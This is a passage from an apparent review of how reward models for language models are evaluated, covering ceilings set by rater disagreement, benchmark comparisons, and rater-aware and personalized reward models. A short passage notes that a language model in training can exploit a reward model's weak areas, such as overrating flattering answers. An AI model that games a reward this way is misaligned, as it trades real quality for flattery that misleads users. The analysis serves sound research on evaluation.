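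Ties probably make the residual look too large, because the retest counted a move to a tie as a failure to repeat the choice. In the extreme case, if all 24 failures were ties and raters forced to choose would have picked their original response in half of them, same-rater agreement would be 84% and the residual 0.32. On the other hand, the retest left out pairs that the person had first called a tie, and people would presumably have been less consistent on those.

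The remaining 36% can't be split further because no two participants judged the same pair. Each judged answers to their own questions, some of them based on their personal details. Using InstructGPT's figure of about 73% for agreement between different raters would give −0.10 for the stable differences between raters, which is impossible.

None of these studies had several people choose between the same two responses and then choose again, but such a study wouldn't have to be very expensive. Suppose one person judges each of 1,000 pairs twice and a second person judges each pair once. If different raters agree 70% of the time and the same rater repeats a choice 78% of the time, the stable share is 0.16. These 3,000 judgments would estimate it to within about 0.06, provided that many raters shared the work. At 50 cents a judgment, the labels would cost $1,500.

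## Reading reward model accuracy against a ceiling

InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and its reward model predicted 72.4% of their choices. That agreement rate is consistent with a ceiling from 73% to 84%, so the model may have been at its limit or up to about 11 points below it. The range is wider for Lv and colleagues, whose system reached 65.7% when scored against the majority label of at least three experts. The ceiling there is at least 71.4%, the figure they call a "practical upper bound", and with three experts per pair it could be as high as 92%.

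Narrowing such a range takes four or five votes per pair, which *TASTE* has.

### Two ceilings for designers' preferences

For this dataset, ten professional designers, in two groups of five, judged images from four image generators on nine criteria, such as typography and color harmony. For each criterion, one group compared every pair of images for each of 80 prompts, giving 4,320 pairs in total, with five votes each.

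The researchers give two ceilings for a model that predicts the majority vote. The first, 0.741, is how often one designer matches a majority that includes that designer's own vote. The second, 0.767, is the score of a predictor that gets every 5–0 and 4–1 pair right and guesses on the 3–2 splits. They consider any accuracy above 0.78 suspect, most likely caused by test data leaking into training or by faulty labels.

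| Votes | Share of pairs | First ceiling | Second ceiling | Two designers agree | One designer matches the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17.3% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4–1 | 36.1% | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 3–2 | 46.6% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Average | | 0.741 | 0.767 | 0.576 | 0.602 |
| Average for coin flips | | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Five people flipping coins would score 0.69 on both published measures, so the designers' 0.741 is only about 5 points above chance. *TASTE* lists the coin-flip value as 0.625, but that is the share of coin-flip pairs that split 3–2. Using it as the baseline makes the designers' margin over chance look like 12 points.

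The last two columns don't have this problem. Two designers agree on 57.6% of pairs, and the published rank correlations give the same figure. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It averages 0.152 across the nine criteria, and (1 + 0.152)/2 is 0.576.

This agreement rate is consistent with a ceiling between 0.58 and 0.69 against a single designer's label, which is below both published ceilings, and between 0.58 and 0.83 against the majority label of five designers. The share of pairs on which all five agreed narrows the second range. That share would be 20.5% if designers in general were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and 16.5% if every pair divided them in the same proportion. The actual share was 17.3%, which puts the ceiling against the majority label between about 0.70 and 0.81,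 before allowing for sampling error.

The second published ceiling treats 3–2 splits as unpredictable, but a model may be able to predict them better than chance. If 70% of designers in general prefer image A, a panel of five will sometimes split 3–2, and 70% of those splits will favor A, so a model that picks A will be right on 70% of them.

A model can do better still by learning the panel's particular tastes, because the same five designers judged all of a group's pairs. Suppose three of them always prefer bold type and two always avoid it. Every pair that differs in this way then splits 3–2 in favor of bold type, and a model that has learned the pattern gets them all right. The range of 0.70 to 0.81 is calculated as if the panel were a random sample of designers. The ceiling for predicting this panel depends on how consistently its members choose, and measuring that would require showing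 them some pairs twice. An accuracy of 0.85 would be possible, but it would be a good reason to check for leaked data.

The researchers argue that the designers don't form camps, because majority preferences among the four generators form a cycle (such as A beats B, B beats C and C beats A) on only 6 to 15% of prompts, depending on the criterion, compared with 21% for random rankings. But a low rate of cycles doesn't rule out camps. Two camps with opposite rankings never produce a cycle, since the larger camp wins every comparison.

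Their best model matched the majority on 61.1% of held-out pairs, while nine existing image-preference models and AI judges scored 50 to 54%. The researchers use the figure of 0.741 to place their model 13 points below a single designer. A fairer comparison is with a sixth designer, who would match the majority of five about 62% of the time, according to the vote shares. The model is therefore roughly level with one designer, although it was the best of several versions and the others scored around 58%. It is still well short of the best possible predictor, because it was right on only 65.3% of unanimous pairs, which a very good model should rarely get wrong.

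### Human baselines on disputed items

Sorting items by how much people agree can distort a comparison meant to separate a model's errors from raters' disagreements. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) re-examined AI judges that rate summaries of code, code readability, and commit messages (short notes explaining a change to code).

Three people rated each code summary. Where all three gave different ratings for content, the AI judge, GPT-4-turbo, agreed with the middle rating with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.45 for Java code and 0.41 for Python. One person's agreement with the other two was about zero, so the AI judge seemed far better than people at the hardest cases.

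But the researchers chose these summaries because the raters disagreed on them, then used the same raters as the human baseline. If three people give ratings of 1, 3 and 5, a judge that gives a 3 matches the middle rating exactly, while none of the three people can match the others. To see how much this mattered, He and colleagues treated one person on each panel as the judge and selected the summaries on which the other two disagreed. This human "judge" beat the human baseline by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. GPT-4-turbo had a smaller lead on the same summaries, 0.26 for Java and 0.30 for Python.

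On unanimous items, the same effect makes AI judges look too weak, because human agreement is perfect by definition. Six people had rated each commit message. When He and colleagues used five of these raters to find the unanimous messages and tested the sixth on them, human agreement was 0.93 for how well the messages described the change and 0.76 for how well they explained the reason for it. GPT-4 still did significantly worse, so the sorting alone does not explain its shortfall.

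The choice of baseline can also reverse an overall result. On readability, Mistral Large's agreement with the median of nine raters was 0.28, which was above the raters' agreement with one another (0.23) but below one rater's agreement with the median of the other eight (0.40). With 124 pieces of code, the gap between 0.28 and 0.40 was not statistically significant. Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, did not consistently improve on the older judges.

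He and colleagues also propose a summary score called Human-Ceiling Agreement, on which random scoring gets 0 and agreement between people gets 1. Despite the name, a system can score above 1. One system got 1.13 on readability, which means its ratings were closer to the individual raters than those raters were to one another.

### Reliability and prompt-level scores

The ceiling on a correlation with ratings depends on how reliable the ratings are, and researchers can estimate reliability in several ways. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) estimates the reliability of one helpfulness rating in HelpSteer2 as 0.48 using all the raters, 0.62 comparing one rater with the others, and 0.78 using only the three ratings that the dataset's makers kept for each response. The highest possible correlation with one person's ratings is then 0.69, 0.79 or 0.88, respectively. The last figure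 is inflated because the makers kept the three ratings that agreed most.

Pairwise accuracy doesn't measure how a reward model's scores compare across prompts. Adding three points to every score for one prompt leaves the accuracy unchanged, and training on comparisons doesn't control such shifts either. In six reward models that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested on HelpSteer2, 34 to 64% of the variance in scores was between prompts, compared with almost none of the variance in the human ratings.

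These shifts don't matter when a developer picks the best response to each prompt, but they do when the developer picks the best from a pool of responses to many prompts. In one experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained otherwise identical models with and without information about each prompt's average rating. Among the larger models, those without this information were slightly more accurate, at 76.1% compared with 75.3%. But when each model selected the top 30% of responses from the whole pool, the models without this information chose responses that people had rated 0.12 points lower on a scale from 0 to 4.

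Differences between prompts also carry useful information. On the original HelpSteer dataset, 26% of the variance in human ratings was between prompts. Subtracting each prompt's average score left every comparison between responses to the same prompt unchanged, but lowered the quality of the selected responses for all six reward models.

### Votes, filtered pairs and checkable answers

Whether rater disagreement limits accuracy depends on where a benchmark's labels come from. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark with one part based on votes and another based on correct answers.

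The first part contains 16,038 votes by 6,120 visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous language models. Scoring leaves out ties. An ensemble of AI judges did best in 2024, matching 68.6% of the votes, and the best reward model, Athene-RM-70B, matched 66.6%. Each comparison has only one vote, so the data can't show how often two visitors would agree. The scores show only that the ceiling is at least about 69%.

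For the second part, Frick and colleagues had language models answer questions with known answers or automatic tests, then paired right answers with wrong ones. Athene-RM-70B chose the right answer 69% of the time, close to its score on the votes. Disagreement between people may explain much of the shortfall on votes, but it can't explain the shortfall on checkable answers, where a perfect model would score 100% unless the answer key or the tests contain mistakes.

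Filtering pairs for agreement can raise the ceiling substantially. Suppose 80% of raters prefer the more popular response in every pair, so a perfect predictor matches one rater 80% of the time. If the benchmark keeps only the pairs on which three raters all agreed, it loses 48% of the pairs, and the same predictor matches 98% of the remaining labels. The predictor is no better than before, and one user in five may still prefer the response it ranks lower.

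Keeping only the pairs on which a small panel agrees doesn't remove every pair on which raters in general are closely divided. Where raters are evenly divided, three of them will still agree by chance on a quarter of the pairs, and the labels on those pairs remain unpredictable.

RewardBench has a similar advantage over raw votes. Its makers chose pairs with an intended winner, and people checked the labels. RM-Bench also fixes the right choice in advance. *RightDiff* (2026) explains that RM-Bench's makers put an error into one response and used differences in style to test whether polish misleads the model. JudgeBench also tests whether a model can recognize correct answers.

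| Benchmark | Source of the label | High score | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, human preference | One visitor's vote | 68.6% | 2024 |
| RewardBench, chat pairs | Chosen pairs with hand-checked labels | 95.3% | October 2026 |
| PPE, correctness | Known answers and automatic tests | 69% | 2024 |
| RM-Bench | An error added on purpose | 92.8% | June 2026 |
| JudgeBench | Known answers and automatic tests | 85.2% | June 2026 |

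The RewardBench score comes from a comparison in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), and the scores for RM-Bench and JudgeBench come from *Skill-RM* (2026). The PPE scores are two years older, and newer models may well do better. A single visitor's vote may also be impossible to predict much of the time, so the table doesn't show that models are worse at predicting votes than at recognizing errors.

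### Equal accuracy, different outcomes

Frick and colleagues also tested how well nine reward models worked in training. Each ranked 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. The researchers then used each reward model's rankings to train a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a language model to favor the better answer in each pair. Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes comparing the trained models' answers, without knowing which model was which.

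| Reward model | Accuracy on checkable answers | Arena score after training | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 60% | 1204 | 1194–1212 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 61% | 1189 | 1181–1198 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 1176 | 1166–1185 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 61% | 1172 | 1163–1180 |
| InternLM2-20B | 63% | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
| No further training | | 1178 | 1168–1187 |

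Three reward models each had 61% accuracy, but the language model trained with ArmoRM did better than the one trained with Nemotron. The smaller InternLM2 reward model was less accurate than the larger one, yet the language model trained with it was clearly better. These differences are modest, since a lead of 31 points means winning about 54% of votes. But four of the nine trained models scored slightly below the model they started from, which suggests that training with those reward models did little or nothing to win visitors' votes.

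Accuracy on the human votes predicted the outcomes better than accuracy on checkable answers. The correlation was highest, at 0.80, when Frick and colleagues gave more weight to the kinds of prompt on which each reward model did worst. They suggest this is because a language model can exploit any of the reward model's weak areas during training. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the outcomes, but the researchers had picked the nine reward models partly for doing well on RewardBench, which limited how much the scores could vary.

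A benchmark's scores can have a correlation of 0.80 with outcomes across nine reward models and still lead a developer to choose a bad one. Suppose four of the reward models lead to good language models and five lead to bad ones. The benchmark gives the same high score to all four good reward models and one bad one, and the same low score to the other four. The correlation between benchmark scores and outcomes is then exactly 0.80. If the bad reward model in the high-scoring group instead scores slightly above the rest, a developer who picks the top scorer gets a bad language model.

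*Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (Viola, 2026) works out such worst cases in general. With K candidates, a correlation r guarantees something about the quality of the choice only if 1 − r² is less than 2.92/K. RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, reports a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models, but with that many candidates, any correlation below 0.987 guarantees nothing about the quality of the choice. These results limit what a correlation can prove, but they don't estimate how often developers choose badly.

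Reward models with similar accuracy can also behave differently under different training methods. In simulations in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, the rank correlation between accuracy and the quality of the result was 0.75 when the reward model only picked the best of several answers, and 0.61 with reinforcement learning, which pushes the language model further from its original behavior.

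One reason is that accuracy gives every pair equal weight, while choosing the best answer depends on which one the reward model ranks first. Suppose one of 32 answers is far better than the rest. A reward model can order 495 of the 496 possible pairs correctly, for an accuracy of 99.8%, and still rank the wrong answer first.

Training also favors high-scoring answers, so it can expose flaws that are rare in test data. Suppose 1 in 200 answers contains flattery that a reward model overrates. Only about 1% of test pairs include such an answer, so the flaw can lower accuracy by at most about 1 percentage point. But if the reward model picks the best of 64 answers, at least one will contain the flattery 27% of the time, and the model may choose a flattering answer in all of those cases. Two reward models can therefore be equally close to the ceiling even though only one has this flaw.

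Accuracy also can't reveal a bias that the raters share, such as a liking for confident but false answers, and a stronger bias can raise the ceiling. If 80% of raters choose the correct answer, two raters agree 68% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. If a confident tone sways raters so that 90% choose the false answer, agreement rises to 82% and the ceiling to 90%. Where the correct answer can be checked, comparing it with the raters' choices can expose the bias.

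### What to report with an accuracy figure

An accuracy figure should come with a description of the target label, because each kind of label has its own ceiling. The target might be one new rater's choice, a panel's majority choice, a known correct answer or, in benchmarks for personalized reward models, a particular user's choice.

For human labels, readers also need the number of raters per pair and their agreement on the test pairs. Researchers should say how they chose the raters and whether those raters also labeled the training data. Publishing the individual votes, as He and colleagues recommend, would let others recalculate the ceiling or compare the model with a rater left out of the panel.

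Researchers who filter pairs should report how many they removed, the rule they used, and the model's accuracy before and after. If the rule used the raters' votes, they should estimate agreement from other raters.

Both the accuracy and the ceiling need an interval. InstructGPT's agreement rate had a margin of ±1.5 points, which widens the possible range for the ceiling from 73–84% to 71–85%. When a dataset has several pairs per prompt or the same raters throughout, the interval should reflect the number of prompts and raters as well as the number of pairs. The 4,320 pairs in *TASTE* come from 720 sets of images and ten designers, so they provide much less evidence about designers in general than 4,320 independent pairs would.

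## Do rater-aware reward models do better?

A rater-aware reward model could improve on a pooled one in three ways. It could predict a particular rater's judgments more accurately, predict which pairs will split raters, or help train a language model whose responses people like better. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others. For example, knowing that a rater is strict helps predict that rater's scores, but not which of two responses they will prefer.

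### A mean and a spread for each response

One design gives each response two numbers instead of one. The mean, r, is how much raters like the response on average, and the spread, s, is how much they differ about it. If raters' liking follows a normal distribution, the share who prefer response A to response B is

P(A preferred) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations. Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is 84%.

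*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that comparisons alone can't determine both the mean and the spread of each response's score. Adding the same amount to every mean changes no prediction, as with ordinary reward scores, and neither does doubling every mean and every spread. The problem is worse in most datasets, which have only one pair of responses per prompt, so a single vote share has to determine two means and two spreads. If 84% of raters prefer A, its mean could be ahead by 1 point with a combined spread (the square root in the formula) of 1, or by 3 points with a combined spread of 3. The votes also don't show which of the two responses divides people.

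Two extra questions about each response solve the problem. Suppose raters say whether a response is acceptable, meaning that their liking is above 0, and whether it is excellent, meaning that it is above 2. If z₁ and z₂ are the values at which Φ gives the two shares of yes answers, then

spread = (2 − 0) / (z₁ − z₂)

mean = 0 + spread × z₁

| Response | Acceptable | Excellent | z₁ | z₂ | Spread | Mean |
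|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 16% | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 69% | 31% | 0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | 1 |

Raters comparing A with B would split evenly, and that result wouldn't reveal that opinions of B vary twice as much.

In the experiments, Fang and colleagues used scores from an existing reward model, Skywork, or from DeepSeek language models in place of human answers to these anchor questions, and set the two thresholds at fixed percentiles of those scores. One judge's score for a response contains no information about how much people differ over it, so any information about disagreement still had to come from the split votes in the preference data.

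The table shows accuracy for models trained on two of the four datasets, using a base model with 3 billion parameters. "Votes" means the human-preference part of PPE.

| Reward model | MultiPref: RewardBench | MultiPref: votes | HelpSteer3: RewardBench | HelpSteer3: votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 71.7% | 59.3% | 79.4% | 60.9% |
| Mean and spread, no anchors | 73.2% | 57.7% | 78.7% | 60.3% |
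| With Skywork anchors | 82.1% | 56.3% | 82.7% | 63.0% |
| With DeepSeek Flash anchors | 80.4% | 58.2% | 83.8% | 61.4% |

Adding a spread without anchors made little difference. Adding anchors helped a lot on RewardBench, but the models trained on MultiPref became worse at predicting visitors' votes. The gains don't show that the spread is useful, because the anchored models, unlike the pooled model, learned from a second judge. A pooled model trained on the same extra labels might have improved just as much.

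### Shared features with weights for each rater

A mean and a spread describe how divided raters are, but not who is on which side. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, propose a model that does. It scores each response on a set of features, and each rater has a weight for every feature:

reward for rater h = w_h1 × feature 1 + w_h2 × feature 2 + …

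Suppose the features are brevity and warmth. Response A scores 2 for brevity and 0 for warmth, while response B scores 0 and 1. A rater with weights of 0.5 and 0.2 gives A a reward of 1.0 and B a reward of 0.2, so the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that this rater will choose A 69% of the time. A rater with weights of −0.3 and 0.8 gives A a reward of −0.6 and B a reward of 0.8, so the formula predicts that this rater will choose A 20% of the time.

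The model learns both the features and each rater's weights from preference labels that carry a rater ID, so nobody has to name the features. For a new rater, the developer keeps the features fixed and fits only that rater's weights, which takes far fewer labels than training a separate model.

Barreto and colleagues also examine how well results on the training raters carry over to other people. For a given model, they prove a limit on the gap between its average loss on the training labels and its average loss across the whole population. With probability 1 − δ, the gap is at most

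(g + √(g² + 18gm(W/n + B))) / 3m

Here m is the number of raters, n is the number of labels from each, and g is ln(2/δ). W is how much the loss varies from label to label for the same rater, and B is how much the average loss varies between raters. More labels per rater shrink W/n but do not change B, just as asking one rater ten times reduces the residual but not the effect of that rater's taste.

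For example, if losses run from 0 to 1, W is 0.10, B is 0.02 and δ is 5%, the limits are:

| Raters | Labels from each | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.107 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.061 |
| 100 | Unlimited | 0.053 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.031 |

With 100 raters, even unlimited labels leave a possible gap of 0.053. Spreading 1,000 labels over 1,000 people gives a much better guarantee. However, one label reveals almost nothing about a person's weights, so learning the features would still take several labels from each of many raters.

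Most of the experiments used simulated raters, who liked or disliked each of 13 measurable features, such as a response's length or its number of adverbs. After seeing ten choices from each new rater, the model correctly predicted about 70% of that rater's other choices, more than the pooled model did. Refitting only the last layer of the pooled model to a rater's ten choices did not improve its accuracy. This suggests that a model trained without rater IDs may not learn the features that divide people.

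The test was favorable. The simulated raters really did choose by a weighted sum of features, and their choices were always consistent. When likes and dislikes are equally common, every simulated rater also has an exact opposite, so a pooled model can't do better than guessing.

A more realistic test used eight or ten existing reward models in place of human raters. The feature-based model matched or beat the pooled one in most cases. But Barreto and colleagues had removed every pair on which fewer than three of the stand-in raters disagreed with the majority, and a pooled model does best on those pairs.

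### Partial pooling toward the average

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, leaves the pooled reward model as it is and learns how each rater turns its scores into ratings:

rating = slope × reward score + offset + noise

A strict rater has a low offset, and a rater who avoids the ends of the scale has a small slope. A few ratings give only a rough estimate of either, so PEBS moves each estimate toward the average for all raters:

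final estimate = ω × rater's own estimate + (1 − ω) × average

ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

τ² is the variance of the true values between raters, and V is the sampling variance of one rater's own estimate. The weight ω has the same form as G, except that the thing measured is now the rater.

In PRISM, where people rated responses on a 100-point scale, the offsets have a variance of 115.7 and the noise has a standard deviation of 23.5. With n ratings, V for the offset is about 23.5²/n. Suppose a rater's scores average 20 points above what the model predicts for a typical person:

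| Ratings from this person | ω | Adjustment to the offset |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 3.5 points |
| 5 | 0.51 | 10.2 points |
| 20 | 0.81 | 16.1 points |
| 100 | 0.95 | 19.1 points |

For 1,394 people in PRISM, the typical error in predicting a rating was 25.5 points with one line for everyone, 23.7 with a separate line for each person and 23.3 with PEBS. PEBS thus reduced the error by 8.6% compared with the shared line. The reduction was only 5.9% when the test ratings came from conversations not used for fitting. P-GenRM, the personalized reward model mentioned earlier, achieved 8.1% on this stricter test.

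Nearly all of the gain comes from rating-scale habits. Adjusting only the offsets gives a gain of 7.5%, out of the full 8.6%, and this gain remains when the reward scores are shuffled so that they contain no information about the responses. PEBS leaves the share of correctly ranked pairs at 68.34%. It can't improve accuracy on preference labels, because a straight line with a positive slope never changes which of two responses scores higher. On MultiPref, where raters compared responses instead of scoring them, the prediction error fell by only 0.5%. Raj attributes this to labels that don't fit the method's normal distributions, but comparisons also remove the differences in strictness between raters that account for most of the gain elsewhere.

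Raj used PEBS scores to relabel preference pairs, then trained language models on them. Accuracy on pairs from new raters rose by 8.8 points for one model and 12.9 for another. But if the new labels depended only on which response scored higher, the adjustments for individual raters could hardly have changed them, and the gain would come from replacing people's choices with labels from the reward model.

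Raj also tested whether age, gender, region, education, political orientation or fluency in English explains raters' slopes and offsets. After correction for multiple tests, only the link between gender and offset remained significant, and it explained 1.8% of the variance. Demographics therefore can't substitute for a few of a rater's own ratings. But the test covered only how people use the scale, so it doesn't show whether demographics predict which responses they prefer.

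The method needs several ratings from each person. With about three, it did worse than using one line for everyone, and with five or more, it did better.

### How much a few groups can explain

If raters fall into a few types, a developer might not need a model of each person. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had a language model read some of a rater's past answers and briefly describe the values behind them. A second model then used that description to predict the rater's other answers.

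They measured usable rater information by how much it reduces the prediction loss. Suppose the loss is 0.90 without information about the rater, 0.80 with the rater's past answers and 0.84 with a short label for the rater's type. The label then keeps 60% of the reduction from past answers (0.06 of 0.10).

Individual profiles kept more than 70% of the usable information on each of four large datasets. Sorensen and colleagues then chose a few profiles and assigned each rater to the one that best predicted their past answers. Two profiles kept 60% of the information on DICES, the chatbot safety ratings, and 51% on OpinionQA, a survey of Americans' opinions. Eight profiles did about as well as a separate profile for each person. On the other two datasets, which covered hate speech and moral judgments, the shared profiles kept at least 20%. Demographics added little except on OpinionQA, where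 political affiliation was a strong predictor.

These are shares of the improvement that rater information makes possible, and that improvement may be small. The two DICES groups may also partly reflect how strict or lenient the raters were, since they judged each conversation on its own. PRISM was the only dataset of chat preferences, and the results from its 8,000 ratings were too noisy to show whether a few groups would work for preference labels.

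### Predicting one person's choices

*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models predict individual raters' choices on real comparisons. Thirty-two professional raters compared pairs from HH-RLHF for helpfulness or harmlessness, with a neutral option, and three raters judged each pair. The models received between one and eight of a rater's earlier choices, sometimes with the rater's spoken explanations or a log of mouse movements, and predicted the same rater's other choices.

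The results below are for pairs on which at least two of the three raters agreed. The figures for one other rater are calculated from how often raters disagreed with the majority.

| Prediction | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| PersonaJudge, average of all versions | 0.490 | 0.527 |
| Majority of three, including the target rater | 0.798 | 0.767 |
| One other rater's choice | About 0.60 | About 0.53 |
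| The rater's own most frequent choice | 0.502 | 0.464 |
| The most frequent choice overall | 0.451 | 0.343 |

The majority's large lead over PersonaJudge is inflated because the target rater's own choice counts toward the majority. At least two of the three raters match any majority, so its average score can't be below 0.667. If all three chose at random, it would still score 0.714. It is fairer to compare PersonaJudge with another individual rater, and it did about as well as one on helpfulness and clearly worse on harmlessness.

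It was also no better than always predicting the rater's most frequent choice on harmlessness, and its advantage on helpfulness was not statistically significant. This baseline matters because some people choose neutral much more often than others, and a model can gain accuracy by learning this habit without learning anything about which responses a person likes. Among the ten raters who did both tasks, those who often chose neutral on one tended to do so on the other (correlation 0.73).

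The models learned something from each rater's examples, since replacing them with another rater's examples lowered accuracy by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness. Explanations helped most. The best overall version used Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight choices the rater had explained. On all pairs, it scored 0.581 for harmlessness and 0.558 for helpfulness, compared with 0.482 and 0.500 for the same model without examples. But explaining a choice took raters about five times as long as making it. The language models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. No rater judged the same pair twice, so the same-rater ceiling is unknown.

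A handful of examples may be too few. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) used a classifier to identify which of four people had written a label and its explanation. It was right 56.5% of the time when given one label and explanation, and 96.4% of the time when given a group of 50. People's habits were stable but hard to see in individual answers. Recognizing how someone explains their labels is also easier than predicting their next choice.

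### A benchmark for individual users

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best reward models reach only 75.9% accuracy at predicting what suits a particular user. The benchmark has 2,830 questions from different users, each with a list of things the user wanted the answer to cover. A language model wrote one answer that followed the list and another that avoided it. The users didn't choose between the answers.

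The 75.9%, from Gemini 3 Flash, is the best result in any of the three subject areas. When given the user's list, the same model scored between 97.8% and 99.1%, which Ma and colleagues treat as the upper bound. But in the main test the models were given neither the list nor the user's history. The gap of more than 20 points is therefore the difference between having a list of what the user wants and having no information about the user. It doesn't show how well a model could do from a user's history, which is the information a personalized system would normally have.

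The scores also reflect things other than taste. People who checked the answers rated the preferred ones about 4.9 out of 5 for general helpfulness and the others 4.3 to 4.6. Simple classifiers using only style features, such as sentence length or the frequency of common words, picked the preferred answer 61 to 65% of the time.

Ma and colleagues also compared pooled and personalized reward models trained on the same data. The personalized models received a summary of the user's history. The table shows the accuracy of both kinds of model, averaged over the three subject areas.

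| Reward model | 3-billion-parameter base | 8-billion-parameter base |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 70.4% | 59.2% |
| Pooled design with user summary added | 68.5% | 61.1% |
| SynthesizeMe | 67.1% | 59.9% |
| GPO | 66.1% | 65.3% |
| VPL | 56.3% | 66.6% |
| PAL | 52.7% | 55.3% |

On the larger base model, GPO and VPL clearly beat the pooled model, SynthesizeMe barely beat it, and PAL did worse. On the smaller base model, all four scored lower than the pooled model, which had the best score overall. This is a hard test for models designed to learn from many choices by the same person, because each user appears only once and the researchers had to adapt the models. The paper also doesn't make clear whether the pooled model received any of the user's history.

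### Predicting where raters split

A direct test of whether a model can predict disagreement would compare its predicted vote shares with the votes of several new raters on each pair. The main benchmarks in the study by Fang and colleagues don't allow this test, because each pair has only one correct answer in RewardBench and one vote in PPE.

Single votes do allow a weaker test, the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the vote. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% scores 0.25. After training on MultiPref, the pooled model scored 0.236 on PPE votes, and the models with Skywork and DeepSeek Flash anchors scored 0.244 and 0.239. After training on HelpSteer3, the pooled model scored 0.267, worse than always predicting 50%, and the model with DeepSeek Flash anchors scored 0.246. Modeling the spread therefore improved the score after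 training on HelpSteer3 but not after training on MultiPref.

PersonaJudge offers some evidence that language models can weakly predict which raters will disagree with the majority. When a rater departed from the majority, the models predicted that rater's exact choice 36.7% of the time for harmlessness and 36.0% for helpfulness. Always predicting the majority choice would score zero on these cases, but guessing at random among the three options would score 33.3%. The models were also 12 to 15 percentage points more likely to depart from the majority when the rater did than when the rater agreed with it.

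Sorensen and colleagues used their value profiles to simulate a population of raters. They report that the predicted probabilities were well calibrated and that the simulation helped explain disagreement on particular items. A developer could use this method to estimate vote shares without collecting many votes on every pair, if the profiles represent the people whose votes matter.

### Producing responses people prefer

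These studies used other models or simulated raters as judges. None asked people whether a rater-aware reward model led to responses they liked better.

Barreto and colleagues had their feature-based model and a pooled model each pick the best of up to 40 responses for simulated raters. The feature-based model's picks won more often, and its lead grew with the number of responses. As in their accuracy tests, the simulated raters followed the kind of rule the feature-based model assumes.

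When Fang and colleagues scored responses with a separate reward model, UltraRM, the anchored models' picks scored higher than the pooled model's. The anchored models also held up better in reinforcement learning. The best picks came from subtracting part of the spread from the mean. Subtracting the whole spread would give response A in the earlier example a score of 0 and response B a score of −1, so the system would choose A even though raters like the two equally on average. Subtracting the spread makes sense if it reflects the model's uncertainty, but if it reflects real differences in taste, it steers the language model away from responses that some people love.

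Ma and colleagues used a language model to check whether responses covered what each user wanted. Across six reward models, the rank correlation between accuracy on their benchmark and these results was only 0.26 when the reward models picked the best of 16 responses and 0.37 after reinforcement learning. With six models, correlations of that size could easily be due to chance, yet Ma and colleagues conclude that their benchmark predicts the results well. InternLM2-1.8B had the lowest benchmark accuracy but led to the second-best responses in both tests.

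A fairly simple test would ask each rater who had supplied labels to compare two responses to new prompts, one chosen by the pooled model and one by a model fitted to that rater, without knowing which was which. If raters preferred the personalized choice 55% of the time, about 780 independent comparisons would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The study would need more if a few people made most of the comparisons.
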